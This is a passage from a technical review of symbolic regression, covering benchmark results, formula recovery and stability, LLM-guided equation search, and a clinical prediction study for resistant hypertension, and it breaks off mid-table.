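The error bound suggests that short formulas should have their best chance of outperforming other models when data are scarce. Wilstrup and Kasak (2021) tested this in *Symbolic regression outperforms other models for small data sets*, using the 48 regression sets with at least 1,000 rows from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks (PMLB), the public collection that also supplied SRBench. Five times for each set, they drew 250 rows for training and tested on the rest, which gave 240 cases. Their symbolic method was the QLattice, a commercial program from the Danish company Abzu, which employed both authors.

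| Model | Cases won (of 240) | Average place (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| QLattice | 132 | 1.7 |
| Random forest (400 trees) | 37 | 2.7 |
| Gradient-boosted trees (400 trees) | 36 | 2.6 |
| Lasso (a sparse linear model) | 32 | 3.9 |
| Decision tree (depth 2) | 3 | 4.1 |

The QLattice's lead is large, but the competing models had little tuning. Wilstrup and Kasak varied only the number of trees in the two tree ensembles and left every other setting at its default. With 250 rows, settings such as the learning rate and the minimum number of cases per branch matter a great deal, because they control how closely the ensemble fits the noise. The scoring also ranks the models, so a win by 0.001 in R² counts as much as a win by 0.3. The data came from the same 122 PMLB sets in which de França counted 62 Friedman variants. Some of those variants have exactly 1,000 rows, so the 48 sets they used probably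 include several. An independent group with well-tuned ensembles might find a much smaller lead.

Symbolic regression can also overfit badly with even fewer rows. De França examined SRBench's smallest sets, those where the number of rows times the number of variables is at most 1,000. The study lists the best and worst of ten runs for 17 of them. When the search returned the most accurate formula on the Pareto front, the worst run had a negative test R² on 12 of the 17. On a set of faculty salaries, one run fitted the training data perfectly and scored below zero on the test data, while another run of the same program scored 0.98. A penalty of 0.01 per node reduced the number of sets with a negative worst run from 12 to 6. A hospital with 80 patients should therefore use the size penalty and still be wary of a single run.

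### The 2025 update

SRBench's website now advises researchers to use a newer edition instead of the 2021 tables. Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) present this edition in *Call for Action*. They ran 25 symbolic methods 30 times each on 24 data sets, 12 in the black-box track and 12 that test known or empirical laws. Several of the researchers wrote programs they tested, including PySR and Operon.

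To choose the 12 black-box sets, they dropped those from 2021 that were too easy, such as the ones where a linear regression reached an R² above 0.99. They then sorted the rest into 12 clusters by size and by how well the earlier methods had done, and took the most typical set from each. They limited Friedman sets to a quarter of the total, and three were included. This made the track more varied, but eight of the 12 sets have 500 rows or fewer, and only two have more than 1,000. Those two have names beginning with BNG, which means that a Bayesian network generated their data to imitate a smaller real set. The track therefore contains no large table of real measurements, such as a bank or an insurer would have.

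No method was the best on every dataset. Some that did poorly overall were the best on one of them, and on an apnea dataset the second-best method was almost as accurate as the best and produced a smaller formula. Brush, GP-GOMEA and GPZGD, all forms of genetic programming, had some of the highest overall scores. Most of the leading methods fit the constants in their formulas numerically, as Operon does.

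The published accuracy curves use the highest test R² that each method reached in its 30 runs on a data set. Aldeia and colleagues call this an optimistic view, which assumes that a user would also run the program 30 times. It inflates scores in general, especially for methods whose results vary widely between runs. Suppose one method scores 0.60 in every run, and another averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the second method's scores follow a bell curve, the best of its 30 runs will be about 0.70, so it will look better than the first. On the faculty salaries, the same rule would give a score of 0.98 and leave out the run that failed. A user can't reproduce the result by running the program 30 times, because picking the best run requires the test outcomes, which in practice are what the user is trying to predict.

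The problem is worst on the smallest sets. The American crime set has 47 rows, so a test set with a quarter of them has only 12. If each run draws its own test rows, as in 2021, some of the variation between runs comes from which 12 states are in the test set, and the best run is best partly because of a lucky draw.

The 2025 edition also dropped the standard machine-learning methods included in 2021. Users can therefore use it to decide which symbolic program to try, but not to estimate how much accuracy they give up by not choosing a black box.

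### Formulas against other readable models

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared only readable models, using 137 regression and 79 yes-or-no classification data sets from PMLB. It tested nine methods on regression and seven on classification, with some methods in both groups. PySR, which represented symbolic regression, was tested only on regression, so the study doesn't show how well symbolic regression handles yes-or-no decisions, which are common in medicine and lending. Among the seven classifiers, explainable boosting machines (EBMs) had a slight lead, naive Bayes came last, and the rest were hard to tell apart.

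The researchers split each regression data set into four parts and used each part once as test data. They tuned each method for up to 50 trials or 6,000 seconds and then trained it for at most 300 seconds on one processor core. EBMs ranked first. Symbolic regression, a neural network that adds up one curve per variable (IGANN), and polynomial regression with a penalty that removes weak terms formed the next group. Plain linear models, single decision trees and nearest-neighbour prediction ranked lower.

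A second test found no significant difference between EBMs and symbolic regression. This is compatible with the ranking, which reflects only which model did better on each data set, because the second test also takes the size of the difference into account. If an EBM did better on 97 of the 137 data sets by tiny margins and symbolic regression did better on the other 40 by larger ones, the second test would show no significant difference. An EBM is therefore slightly more likely to be the better of the two, but the difference will usually be small.

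#### Why the ranking falls as the data grow

Symbolic regression did very well on the smaller data sets, but its accuracy relative to the other methods declined as the number of rows increased. PySR has to evaluate every candidate formula on every row, so Billa and colleagues tested whether it needed more time on larger sets. Raising the limit from 300 to 900 seconds on ten of them barely changed its accuracy. The chosen formulas also stayed very short however many rows there were, and the researchers conclude that the rule for choosing a formula penalises length too heavily.

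PySR's default rule can choose a less accurate formula because it considers any formula whose error is at most 1.5 times the lowest. If the most accurate formula has an R² of 0.90, one with an R² of 0.85 is still eligible and will be chosen if it is short enough. This is a sensible safeguard with 100 rows, when the 0.05 difference may be noise. With 50,000 rows the difference is almost certainly real, but the rule applies the same margin.

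The test with extra time is inconclusive, though, because if the selection rule discards longer formulas, a longer search can find better ones without changing the result. A more direct test would be to choose the most accurate formula on the Pareto front and see whether the gap closes. PySR users can do this with one setting, but the formula will be longer.

#### Shifted data

In a separate experiment, the researchers tested the models on outcomes unlike those in training. They sorted each data set by outcome, split it into quarters, and tested the models on each quarter after training them on the other three. With hospital costs, for example, the models in one round would train on all but the most expensive quarter of patients and then predict the costs of that quarter. EBMs, symbolic regression and IGANN still ranked highest. Polynomial regression and decision trees fell in the ranking,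 while the simple penalised linear model (lasso) rose.

This is some evidence that short formulas stay accurate when conditions change, and it fits with the ball-flight example in Ferguson and colleagues. But the experiment tests only one kind of shift, the removal of a band of outcomes. In two of the four rounds that band is a middle quarter, so the models have seen both higher and lower outcomes. Other shifts, such as a change in how a hospital records a diagnosis or in who applies for loans, could still make a formula less accurate.

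#### Which data sets the study used

Billa and colleagues say that they removed synthetic data sets, but many seem to have stayed in. They started with PMLB's 271 regression sets. The 2021 SRBench took all 252 of its sets from PMLB, and 206 of these are synthetic (the 130 with known formulas and 76 of the other 122). Removing those 206 would leave only 65 sets, but the study has 137. Unless PMLB has changed a great deal since 2021, at least half of the 137 are synthetic, and the Friedman family is by far the largest group that could account for them.

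This would help both leading methods. Friedman's formula is short, and it is a sum of terms in one variable plus a single term in a pair of variables, which is the form that an EBM fits. Many Friedman sets also add variables that have no effect on the outcome. Billa and colleagues were surprised at how well PySR coped with large numbers of variables, and credited the step in which it picks the most useful ones before searching. That step would work particularly well on data where only five variables matter. The ranking might survive without the Friedman sets, but someone would have to rerun the analysis to find out.

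The study, like the 2025 SRBench, includes no black-box models for comparison. The closest link to such models is an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, which Billa and colleagues cite as strong evidence against an accuracy–interpretability trade-off. That comparison focused on additive models such as EBMs and did not cover symbolic regression.

### Gradient-boosted trees and tabular foundation models

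Black-box models have improved since 2021. *Evolutionary Adversarial Dataset Generation Uncovers Issues in XGBoost* (2026) notes that tree ensembles are still among the strongest methods for regression on tables. But tabular foundation models now match or beat them. These are transformers trained once, on millions of artificial tables. For a new data set, the model takes the rows with known outcomes and the rows to predict as input, and predicts the missing outcomes without further fitting. The best-known family is TabPFN, from Prior Labs.

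TabArena, a benchmark with 38 classification sets and 13 regression sets, compares each method's error with the lowest error that any method reached. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs' report from September, the best method's error was on average 2.1% below that of TabPFN-3.5 on one TabArena leaderboard and 8.9% below it on another. For CatBoost, the strongest gradient-boosted tree program in the comparison, the gaps were 10.9% and 18.5% after extensive tuning. This implies that TabPFN-3.5's errors were roughly a tenth smaller than CatBoost's. If the error is the root-mean-square error and CatBoost has an R² of 0.60, a method with a tenth less error has an R² of about 0.68.

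The lead is recent and growing. In May, *TabPFN-3* (2026) put its model 276 Elo points ahead of tuned CatBoost on one leaderboard, which corresponds to winning about 83% of the time. In September, TabPFN-3.5 led by at least 450 points, a win rate of about 93%. *TabICLv2* (2026) reports that on the 13 regression sets, an untuned model of the same kind was second only to AutoGluon, which spends four hours tuning and combining many models. *TabICLv2* also notes that one rival, TabDPT, was trained on real data sets and may have seen some of the test data. Models trained only on artificial tables don't have this problem.

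A symbolic program that tied with XGBoost in 2021 would therefore probably trail the best black-box model today. How far it would trail on real data is uncertain, because neither of the two large recent studies of symbolic methods includes a foundation model. Evidence on sample size suggests that a formula is most likely to keep up on datasets of a few hundred rows and to fall furthest behind on tens of thousands, where PySR did worse even relative to other readable models.

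*Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment* (Otte, Franke and Hutter, 2026) applies the foundation-model approach to symbolic regression. Its model, RASR, reads a table and writes formulas for it, and a numerical routine then adjusts the constants. Earlier models of this kind did worse than genetic programming on real data, which the researchers attribute to overly clean training data. They trained RASR on about 62 million artificial tables with correlated variables, irrelevant columns and, in most cases, noise. They then rewarded it for formulas that predicted held-back rows well and penalised it for long ones.

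On the black-box track of the 2025 SRBench, RASR had the best average rank for test R² of all the methods evaluated. Versions of RASR with different length penalties took three of the five places on the Pareto front of error and size. This is an advance for symbolic regression, though the track is the small one described above, and RASR trained on tables of at most 1,024 rows.

#### Where the formula wins

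In the one direct comparison of PySR and TabPFN, PySR was far more accurate. *TabularMath* (2026) uses tables generated from mathematical word problems, including 100 families of problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school exercises. Each row contains the numbers from one version of a problem, and the outcome is its answer. The models trained on the 102 rows with the lowest answers and had to predict higher ones. PySR predicted 76.1% of the answers exactly, and TabPFN v2.5 predicted 7.8%. PySR solved 72 of the 100 families, and TabPFN solved two.

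Part of this comes from the scoring. On 33 families the R² was above 0.8 while fewer than a fifth of the answers were exact, so a prediction could be close and still count as wrong. PySR also received only the main inputs of each problem, which made its search easier. But TabPFN does have a real weakness, because it got only a third of the answers right even when the answer was a weighted sum of the inputs. The test answers were higher than any it had seen, and it did not continue the pattern exactly.

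The contest is more like physics than medicine because every outcome follows exactly from a rule. Outcomes for patients and borrowers don't, and an error of 1% in a predicted blood pressure is harmless. Even on the word problems, PySR's advantage depended on the rule being short. Every symbolic or formula-based method in the test failed on 23 of the 49 families that went beyond linear, multiplicative, quadratic and rational formulas.

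### Computing time

Finding a formula is slow. The 2021 SRBench took 1.29 million core-hours, or about 147 years on a single processor core. The 2025 edition allowed each run up to six hours of tuning and one hour of training, so the 30 runs behind a single point on its curves could take 210 hours. The researchers put the total at nearly two years on one core. That is about an hour for each of the 18,000 runs, so the total seems to leave out tuning.

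| Method | Time allowed or used |
|---|---|
| XGBoost, default settings | 0.5 to 2 seconds per 1,000 rows |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1 to 2 seconds per 1,000 rows |
| CatBoost, default settings | 2 to 6 seconds per 1,000 rows |
| XGBoost, tuned | 280 to 690 seconds per 1,000 rows |
| CatBoost, tuned | 490 to 1,110 seconds per 1,000 rows |
| PySR in Billa and colleagues | 300 seconds for the final run, after up to 6,000 of tuning |
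| Symbolic methods in SRBench 2025 | up to 1 hour, after up to 6 hours of tuning |

The figures for trees and TabPFN are medians from TabArena in Prior Labs' report, and foundation models normally run on a graphics card, so the table gives only orders of magnitude. With tuning included, symbolic regression is not much slower than a carefully tuned CatBoost on a few thousand rows. The comparison with CatBoost's default settings is more informative, because tuning reduced its average gap to the best method only from 19.0% to 18.5% on one leaderboard and from 11.0% to 10.9% on the other, while taking about 200 times as long. An analyst who wants to know how much accuracy a formula loses can therefore get a good black-box baseline in seconds.

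The order reverses at prediction time. TabPFN-3.5 takes 0.4 to 0.5 seconds to predict 1,000 rows, roughly 12 to 20 times as long as a tuned CatBoost without ensembling, because it processes the training data along with the new rows. A short formula takes only a few arithmetic operations per row, which a clinician could do on a pocket calculator.

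## Whether the search finds the right formula, and the same one twice

A formula can predict well and still have the wrong form. A lender who only needs a score may not mind, but scientists and doctors often want a formula because it seems to reveal how something works. With real data they usually can't check whether it does, because nobody knows the true formula. Researchers therefore test formula recovery by generating data from a formula they know, giving the program only the data, and checking whether it returns that formula.

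### How researchers score recovery

The same law can be written in many ways, such as Y/(2·(1 + σ)), Y/(2 + 2σ) and 0.5·Y/(1 + σ). *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* (2025) points out that many formulas have a potentially infinite number of equivalents of similar length. A scorer therefore has to check whether two formulas compute the same thing, however they are written.

In ERBench, their 2026 benchmark, Kahlmeyer and colleagues count a formula g as a recovery of the true formula f if either

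f − g = c₀ or f / g = c₁

for some constant c₀ or some non-zero constant c₁. By this rule q₁·q₂/r² counts as Coulomb's law even without the constant k. But 2·f + 3 doesn't count as f, because it is both rescaled and shifted. No algorithm can decide equivalence for every formula, so the researchers check it numerically. They evaluate both formulas at 1,000 random points, with each variable between −100 and 100, and see whether the difference or the ratio stays the same. In a trial on physics formulas this check was right every time, as was algebra software, and it took 0.03 seconds instead of 2.55.

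They also give partial credit through the Jaccard index, the share of distinct sub-expressions that the two formulas have in common. If the true formula is (x + y)·z and the program returns (x + y) + z, the two share x, y, z and x + y. These are four of the six distinct sub-expressions across both formulas, so the index is 0.67.

Some researchers accept a much looser standard. In *Towards symbolic regression for interpretable clinical decision scores*, Aldeia, Romano and colleagues (2025) ran their program Brush on the 130 known-formula data sets of the 2021 SRBench. More than half of the results had an R² above 0.999, and they conclude that Brush recovers about half of the equations, though they concede that its if-then splits and extra constants may prevent exact recovery. A high R² is weak evidence of the right form. Between 0 and 1, x − x³/6 matches sin x with an R² of 0.9999, but at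 x = 3 it gives −1.5, while sin x is 0.14.

### Recovery of secret formulas

ERBench has a public set of 10,000 formulas for practice and a secret set of 1,000 for the test. Developers download data points, run their own programs and submit the results. The website shuffles the problems, rows and variables for each request and returns only average scores, so nobody can work out the answers by trying repeatedly. Kahlmeyer and colleagues ran five symbolic programs with their default settings, plus a linear regression for comparison:

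| Method | Kind of search | Formulas recovered | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | genetic programming | 29% | 0.49 |
| gplearn | genetic programming | 5% | 0.27 |
| DSR | reinforcement learning | 0% | 0.28 |
| E2E | pre-trained transformer | 0% | 0.17 |
| Operon | genetic programming | 0% | 0.13 |
| Linear regression | none | 0% | 0.25 |

Operon was the most accurate method in the 2021 SRBench, but it recovered no formulas in ERBench. A method can predict accurately without finding the right formula, though some of the gap may come from rounding. Operon attaches a constant to every variable, and *Bias and Variance Analysis of Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods* (Kammerer, Kronberger and Winkler, 2024) reports that the Operon formulas published with SRBench showed only three decimal places. If ERBench's formulas were rounded in the same way, x² + 1.999·x would fail as a recovery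 of x² + 2·x.

The linear regression had almost the same Jaccard index as DSR. It can't produce a nonlinear formula, but its formula is short and has few wrong pieces, whereas the symbolic programs often returned long formulas with many wrong pieces.

How often PySR succeeds depends mostly on the length of the formula. On the physics equations in the AI Feynman set, it recovered nearly all those with one to three operators and almost none with more than 13, probably because the number of possible formulas grows so quickly with length. By the counting formula in the section on theory, three variables and four arithmetic operators give about 26,000 trees with three operators and 2.4 × 10²⁰ with 13. The Cockcroft–Gault equation has four operators before the adjustment for sex, so a search might well find a medical formula of that size if the data were clean, but a formula that combined a dozen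 risk factors would be close to the limit of what it could recover.

Recovery also fell steadily with added noise and rose steadily with more data, but these effects were smaller. On 40 of the physics equations, PySR recovered 96.5% with only five data points per variable and 100% with 80.

The range of the data also matters, especially for pre-trained transformers. Kahlmeyer and colleagues tested three of these on the simple curve y = x². The models did well when the x values fell within the range they were trained on, but recovered the formula much less often when the researchers shifted that range. Measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of single dollars might therefore be enough to change the formula a user gets.

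### Known laws and real measurements

The 2025 SRBench includes a harder test with 12 small data sets. Several contain historical measurements, such as Edwin Hubble's measurements of galaxy speeds, and others contain data generated from known laws with 1% to 20% noise. Aldeia and colleagues found that only one of the 25 programs, ITEA, retrieved one of the laws.

That law is Leavitt's, which relates the brightness of certain pulsating stars to the logarithm of their pulsation period P. ITEA's version was −0.94·log P. The researchers give its size as three nodes, which fits only if the table already contained log P as a variable, since taking the logarithm would add a fourth. If so, ITEA only had to find a straight line, which linear regression would also have found.

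Kepler's third law links a planet's distance from the Sun, a, to the length of its year. In Earth units the year is a^1.5. The closest formula to it in accuracy and size was

1.98·tanh(0.66·a − 0.56) + 0.78,

with an R² of 1.00. Here tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1, so the formula can never exceed 2.76. The researchers had standardised the data, which means subtracting each variable's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If they did so over all six planets that Kepler knew, 2.76 corresponds to a year of about 37 Earth years. Saturn, the outermost of the six, takes 29. Uranus takes 84 and Neptune 165.

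The excellent fit is not surprising, because the formula has four fitted constants and only six planets were available. With a quarter of them held back, it was fitted to four or five planets and tested on one or two. Standardising the data also made the true law harder to find. The law, a^1.5, has three nodes on the raw data but needs about eleven on standardised data, one more than the tanh formula.

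Other substitutes omitted variables that the true laws include. The pressure of a gas depends on its amount, temperature and volume, but the formula closest to the ideal gas law had no temperature in it and still reached an R² of 0.99. The one for Newton's law of gravity omitted the distance between the two masses and had an R² of 0.90. A physicist would reject either at once, but a doctor would find it much harder to judge a similar formula for a disease that nobody fully understands.

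### When noise hides the formula

Noise in the data can make the true formula impossible to identify, however good the search is. *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* (Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues, 2022) shows that a method can learn the true formula when the noise is low, but that no method can once the noise passes a certain level.

Minimum description length, the score that adds up the bits needed for a formula and for its errors, gives a feel for this limit. Suppose the true formula has five more operators than a shorter rival, and the rival is typically off by 1. By the earlier count, the extra operators cost about 36 bits. With m data points and noise of standard deviation σ, the better fit of the true formula saves

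(m/2)·log₂(1 + 1/σ²) bits.

With 100 points and σ = 1, the true formula saves 50 bits and is the better choice. With σ = 2 it saves only 16, so the shorter, wrong formula is the better choice on the evidence. The true formula would need about 224 points to be the better choice at that noise level, and about 1,270 at σ = 5. Patient and loan records tend to be noisy, so even a perfect search might correctly select a formula that leaves out part of the mechanism.

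A wrong formula can still give the best predictions. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues found that choosing formulas by their probability gives optimal predictions on new data both when noise is low enough to recover the true formula and when it is too high. They found that prediction is hard for every approach only in the transition between these two phases.

Some programs fail long before any such limit. The AI Feynman program, from the researchers who compiled the test set of the same name, searches for symmetries and other regularities in the data. Kammerer and colleagues report that it was the most accurate of ten methods on noiseless data and the least accurate at the highest noise level that SRBench uses. Its typical systematic error rose from practically zero to 5.3, compared with 0.02 at the highest noise level for GP-GOMEA, a genetic programming system.

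### Different runs, different formulas

Genetic programming depends on random choices, so two runs on the same data may return different formulas. A new sample of data can change the result again. Kammerer and colleagues studied this with formulas already published by SRBench. For each of 116 physics problems at four noise levels, each method had produced ten formulas from ten different random samples. The researchers calculated the predictions of all ten at 10,000 new points and split the error into two parts:

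- Bias is the gap between the average prediction of the ten formulas and the truth.
- Variance is how widely the ten predictions spread around their average.

They illustrate the difference between bias and variance by fitting polynomials to ten noisy points from 0.1·x + sin x, and repeating this 1,000 times with new points. Polynomials of degree two are too stiff to follow the wave, which is bias. Those of degree nine are almost right on average, but any single one may be far off, which is variance. Degree four is a reasonable compromise.

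Operon and GP-GOMEA had the lowest bias and were also among the lowest in variance. Operon's formulas were the longest of any genetic programming method, and Kammerer and colleagues note that they might look very different from run to run, but their predictions were very consistent. Across methods, formula length had no clear connection with variance. These results are reassuring for someone who wants predictions, at least on physics problems with few variables and 10,000 training rows.

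But the study compared only predictions, and someone who wants to read the formulas needs to know how much they change. *NeuronSeek* (2025) tested this more directly by running genetic programming from ten random starting points on two real data sets, one on the sound made by aircraft wings and one on speech sounds. As more noise was added, the ten runs produced nearly ten different formulas. The paper promotes a rival method, and some of the ten formulas may have computed almost the same thing, as Operon's did. Still, someone who saw only one formula would not know that the others existed.

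Other data sets give steadier results. In *Evolving Explanations* (2026), PySR returned a formula of three nodes every time on a second artificial problem of Friedman's. That consistency doesn't make it right. The problem's true formula is

√(x₁² + (x₂·x₃ − 1/(x₂·x₄))²),

and three nodes have room for two variables at most. Over the usual ranges x₂·x₃ is by far the largest part, so a search that stops there is stable, accurate and incomplete.

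*Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports a similar case with simulated lung tumours under chemotherapy and radiotherapy. Over 25 runs, the search repeatedly found the core terms for drug effects and tumour growth, but it never found one true term, for the part of the radiation effect that rises with the square of the dose. The paper describes this term's contribution as negligible at the simulated doses, which went up to 2 gray. By the paper's own coefficients, however, the term is a fifth as large as the linear radiation term at 2 gray and equal to it at 10 gray. All 25 formulas would therefore underestimate the effect of a large single dose.

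A formula that a lender uses for scoring explains the score exactly, even if another run would have produced a different formula. Saying that a formula explains why people default or fall ill is a much stronger claim. Suppose ten runs give ten formulas of similar accuracy, and three include blood sodium. A doctor shown one of those three might conclude that sodium drives the disease, while a doctor shown one of the other seven might not consider sodium at all. The ten formulas belong to a Rashomon set, a group of models with similar accuracy, so we can't use accuracy to tell which doctor is right.

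Repeating the search is an easy partial remedy. *Modeling the Optical Properties of Biological Structures using Symbolic Regression* (2025) recommends several runs with different random seeds, and counts how many of them produce each formula. A formula deserves little trust as an explanation if it appears in one run out of ten, and more if it appears in all of them. Even then, Friedman's problem and the missing radiation term show that every run can make the same omission. It would also make sense to vary the sample of data, since changing only the seed shows only how much the result depends on randomness in the search.

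### Predicting outside the data

A formula that has captured the mechanism should keep working where there were no data. In the ball experiment of Ferguson and colleagues, PySR could use sines and exponentials as well as arithmetic, and its Pareto front included the formula that had generated the data. The simple neural network failed when the researchers hid the second half of the flight, but did reasonably well when they hid the middle instead. Besides PySR, only a Gaussian process succeeded at both tasks. It predicts from nearby points using a similarity rule that the user chooses, and its results varied greatly with that choice.

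A thrown ball is an easy case because its path is a parabola, so fitting a quadratic would have worked as well. Polynomials fail badly when the true curve isn't a polynomial. Kahlmeyer and colleagues show this with a cooling object, whose temperature falls exponentially towards that of the room. They fitted polynomials to the first 35 minutes and picked the best with a criterion that penalises extra terms. The chosen polynomial was accurate over those 35 minutes but predicted that the object would then become colder than the room. PySR's formula predicted the later temperatures much better.

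The polynomial and the tanh version of Kepler's law are formulas too, but a formula must have the right form to extrapolate well. A good fit inside the data is poor evidence that it does. Users can at least test a formula by holding back the highest or lowest values and checking what it predicts for extreme inputs, such as a planet ten times as far away.

### Searches guided by language models

A language model brings scientific knowledge to the search. If the variables are called "charge" and "distance", it can propose an inverse square before it sees any data. The equations in the usual tests are in textbooks, so it is hard to tell whether the model discovered a formula or recalled it. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gave a small language model the AI Feynman problems, and the model's error dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, which suggests that it recalled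 the answers.

They designed their benchmark to prevent this in two ways. For 111 problems, they rearranged a known equation to solve for one of its inputs. Coulomb's law, for example, would become r = √(k·q₁·q₂/F), which is correct but unfamiliar. For the other 128, they added an invented but plausible term to a known model from chemistry, biology, physics or materials science. When they asked the language models to guess the formulas without any data, the best model got 7% of the rearranged equations right and almost none of those with invented terms.

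When given data, the best system recovered 31.5% of the rearranged equations. Another language model scored the answers by comparing the forms and ignoring the constants, and it agreed with human judges on 94.6% of a sample. Another system, LaSR, came within 10% of every test value on half of the rearranged problems but found the right form on only 6%. Every method had larger errors outside the range of its training data, but the methods that found the right form more often predicted more accurately there.

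The language models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer systems score much higher. *InsightSR* (2026) reports exact recovery of 95% of the AI Feynman equations, and predictions within 10% on 80% of the rearranged problems, up from a previous best of 50% by LaSR. The 80% figure measures fit, and LaSR's results show that a system can fit the data far more often than it finds the right formula. *A-SR* (2026) adds that rearranged equations may still contain patterns that a language model recognises, and that the problem descriptions give hints.

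*Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of dividing the work between a language model and PySR on 74 AI Feynman equations and seven harder ones. When the model wrote the formulas itself, it was nearly perfect on familiar ones, such as a standard oscillator, but failed on unusual ones for bacterial growth and the stretching of materials. When PySR wrote the formulas and the model picked the final one, the model sometimes chose badly between similar candidates. The best results came when the model chose only the variables, operators and size limits, PySR then searched, and fixed numerical rules determined which formulas to keep.

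The researchers also applied this arrangement to battery lifetimes, where nobody knows the true law. It returned

log₁₀(life) = 3.208 − 9.535·d + 4.475·|0.0411 − d|,

where d measures how far the battery's voltage curve shifts between its 10th and 100th charging cycles. On 40 test batteries the R² was 0.83. Xie and colleagues read the bend at d = 0.0411 as the point where mild degradation becomes severe. By the formula, however, each further 0.01 of shift cuts the predicted life by 28% before the bend and by only 11% after it. A battery engineer can question that interpretation because the formula is short enough to check, whether or not it is the true law.

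Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, tested fourteen more recent models on 118 problems from current research. They first asked the models to write down the published law for each problem from a description of the variables alone. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, 44%. The researchers then invented a variant of each law and let the models run simulated experiments to find it. A model scored 0.5 for the published form, 0.75 for also including most of the new terms, and 1 for the complete variant. GPT-6 averaged 0.72. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.59, not far above the 0.5 a model would get for finding only the published law.

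On real data, Huang and colleagues scored each formula for its fit and separately for whether it respected known scientific constraints. In one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also the more scientifically valid in 53.6% of cases, barely better than chance. The weaker models often found formulas as good as those of the leading models but submitted worse ones.

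## Studies on patient data

Studies on patient data have no known formula to check against, so researchers compare a formula's predictions with those of other models and judge whether the formula makes medical sense. There are few such studies, and several use only about a thousand patients from a single hospital group.

### A formula for resistant hypertension

La Cava, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A flexible symbolic regression method for constructing interpretable clinical prediction models*, tried to identify patients who should be tested for primary aldosteronism, a condition in which the adrenal glands release too much of a hormone that raises blood pressure. It may affect up to 1% of American adults and responds well to treatment, but doctors often miss it. Guidelines recommend testing people who have high blood pressure with unexplained low potassium, and people with apparent treatment-resistant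 hypertension, who take four kinds of blood-pressure drug, or take three and still have high readings.

The data came from about 1,200 primary-care patients in the University of Pennsylvania's health system. A study physician read each patient's chart and recorded whether the patient had each condition, and a second physician reviewed the unclear cases. The models were trained to predict these judgments from 331 variables, including blood pressures, laboratory results, prescriptions and the number of mentions of hypertension in the notes. The researchers trained on 899 patients and tested on 300. They chose 100 of the test patients because a hand-written rule had flagged them, so resistant hypertension was more common in the test set (24%) than in the training set (11%).

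#### How FEAT builds its features

Their program, FEAT, starts from logistic regression, a standard model that adds up weighted variables and turns the sum s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Ordinary logistic regression uses the variables as they are, but FEAT builds its own features from them:

s = β₁·φ₁(x) + β₂·φ₂(x) + …

Each feature φ is a small expression tree with a weight β. La Cava and colleagues restricted the trees to comparisons and the logical operations AND, OR and NOT. A feature such as "calcium above 10.1" equals 1 if true and 0 if false. FEAT sets the cut-off much as a decision tree does, by looking for the value that best separates patients who have the condition from those who don't.

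FEAT searches by genetic programming, with each member of the population being a set of features. It fits weights for each set and favours sets with low error and small size. When two features carry nearly the same information, it can drop one, and at the end it deletes branches that barely affect the predictions. On 20 benchmark problems, the restricted operations and this pruning more than halved the size of the formulas with little loss of accuracy. Allowing only a single feature shrank the formulas by another 71% but made them much less accurate.

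To choose one formula from the Pareto front, the researchers held out a fifth of the training data and took the formula with the lowest error on that held-out data. The result still depended on the random seed, so they ran FEAT ten times, discarded the worst quarter of the formulas and kept the smallest of the rest. They call this procedure ad hoc, but it addresses the instability between runs described in earlier sections.

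#### Accuracy and size

The study reports two measures of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance. AUPRC summarises the trade-off between sensitivity, the share of cases that the model finds, and precision, the share of flagged patients who really are cases. A perfect model has an AUPRC of 1, and random guessing gives roughly the share of cases, here 0.24. For resistant hypertension, the hardest of the conditions, the test results were:

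| Model | AUPRC | AUROC | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees, averaged) | 0.90 | 0.96 | 119,760 |
| FEAT | 0.78 | 0.93 | 11 |
| Logistic regression, all variables | 0.78 | 0.91 | 331 |
| Logistic regression, sparse | 0.74 | 0.87 | 130 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.57 | 0.86 | 331 |
| Decision tree | 0.24 | 0.47 | 67 |

FEAT matched the best logistic regression with far fewer parts, but it scored 0.12 lower than the random forest. In repeated cross-validation on the training patients the gap was smaller, 0.69 against 0.75. FEAT performed almost as well as the random forest on conditions that were easier to recognise. For high blood pressure with low potassium, both had an AUPRC of 0.96, and FEAT's formula had a size of 8.

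The decision tree did no better than chance, probably partly because of its tuning. The researchers tried maximum depths from 10 to 110, so they never tested a tree limited to three or four questions, the kind a doctor could read. They also left out gradient-boosted trees and explainable boosting machines (EBMs).

The table's sizes for FEAT leave out weights, cut-offs and plus signs, and the 130 for sparse logistic regression counts only variables. If we count nodes as in earlier sections, FEAT's formula has about 33 and the logistic regression has about 520. FEAT's formula is therefore over Aldeia's limit of 10 or 20, but it is easier to read than its size suggests because it is a plain sum of six terms.

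#### The formula and two invented patients

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| More than one visit while taking three or more blood-pressure drugs | +1.33 |
| Mean systolic pressure (the upper reading) above 128.6 mmHg | +0.95 |
| Variation from year to year in the number of visits while taking two drugs | −0.52 per unit |
| Typically 1.25 or more visits a year while taking four or more drugs | +0.49 |
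| More than 40 mentions of hypertension in the notes | +0.42 |
| Highest blood calcium above 10.1 mg/dL | +0.40 |

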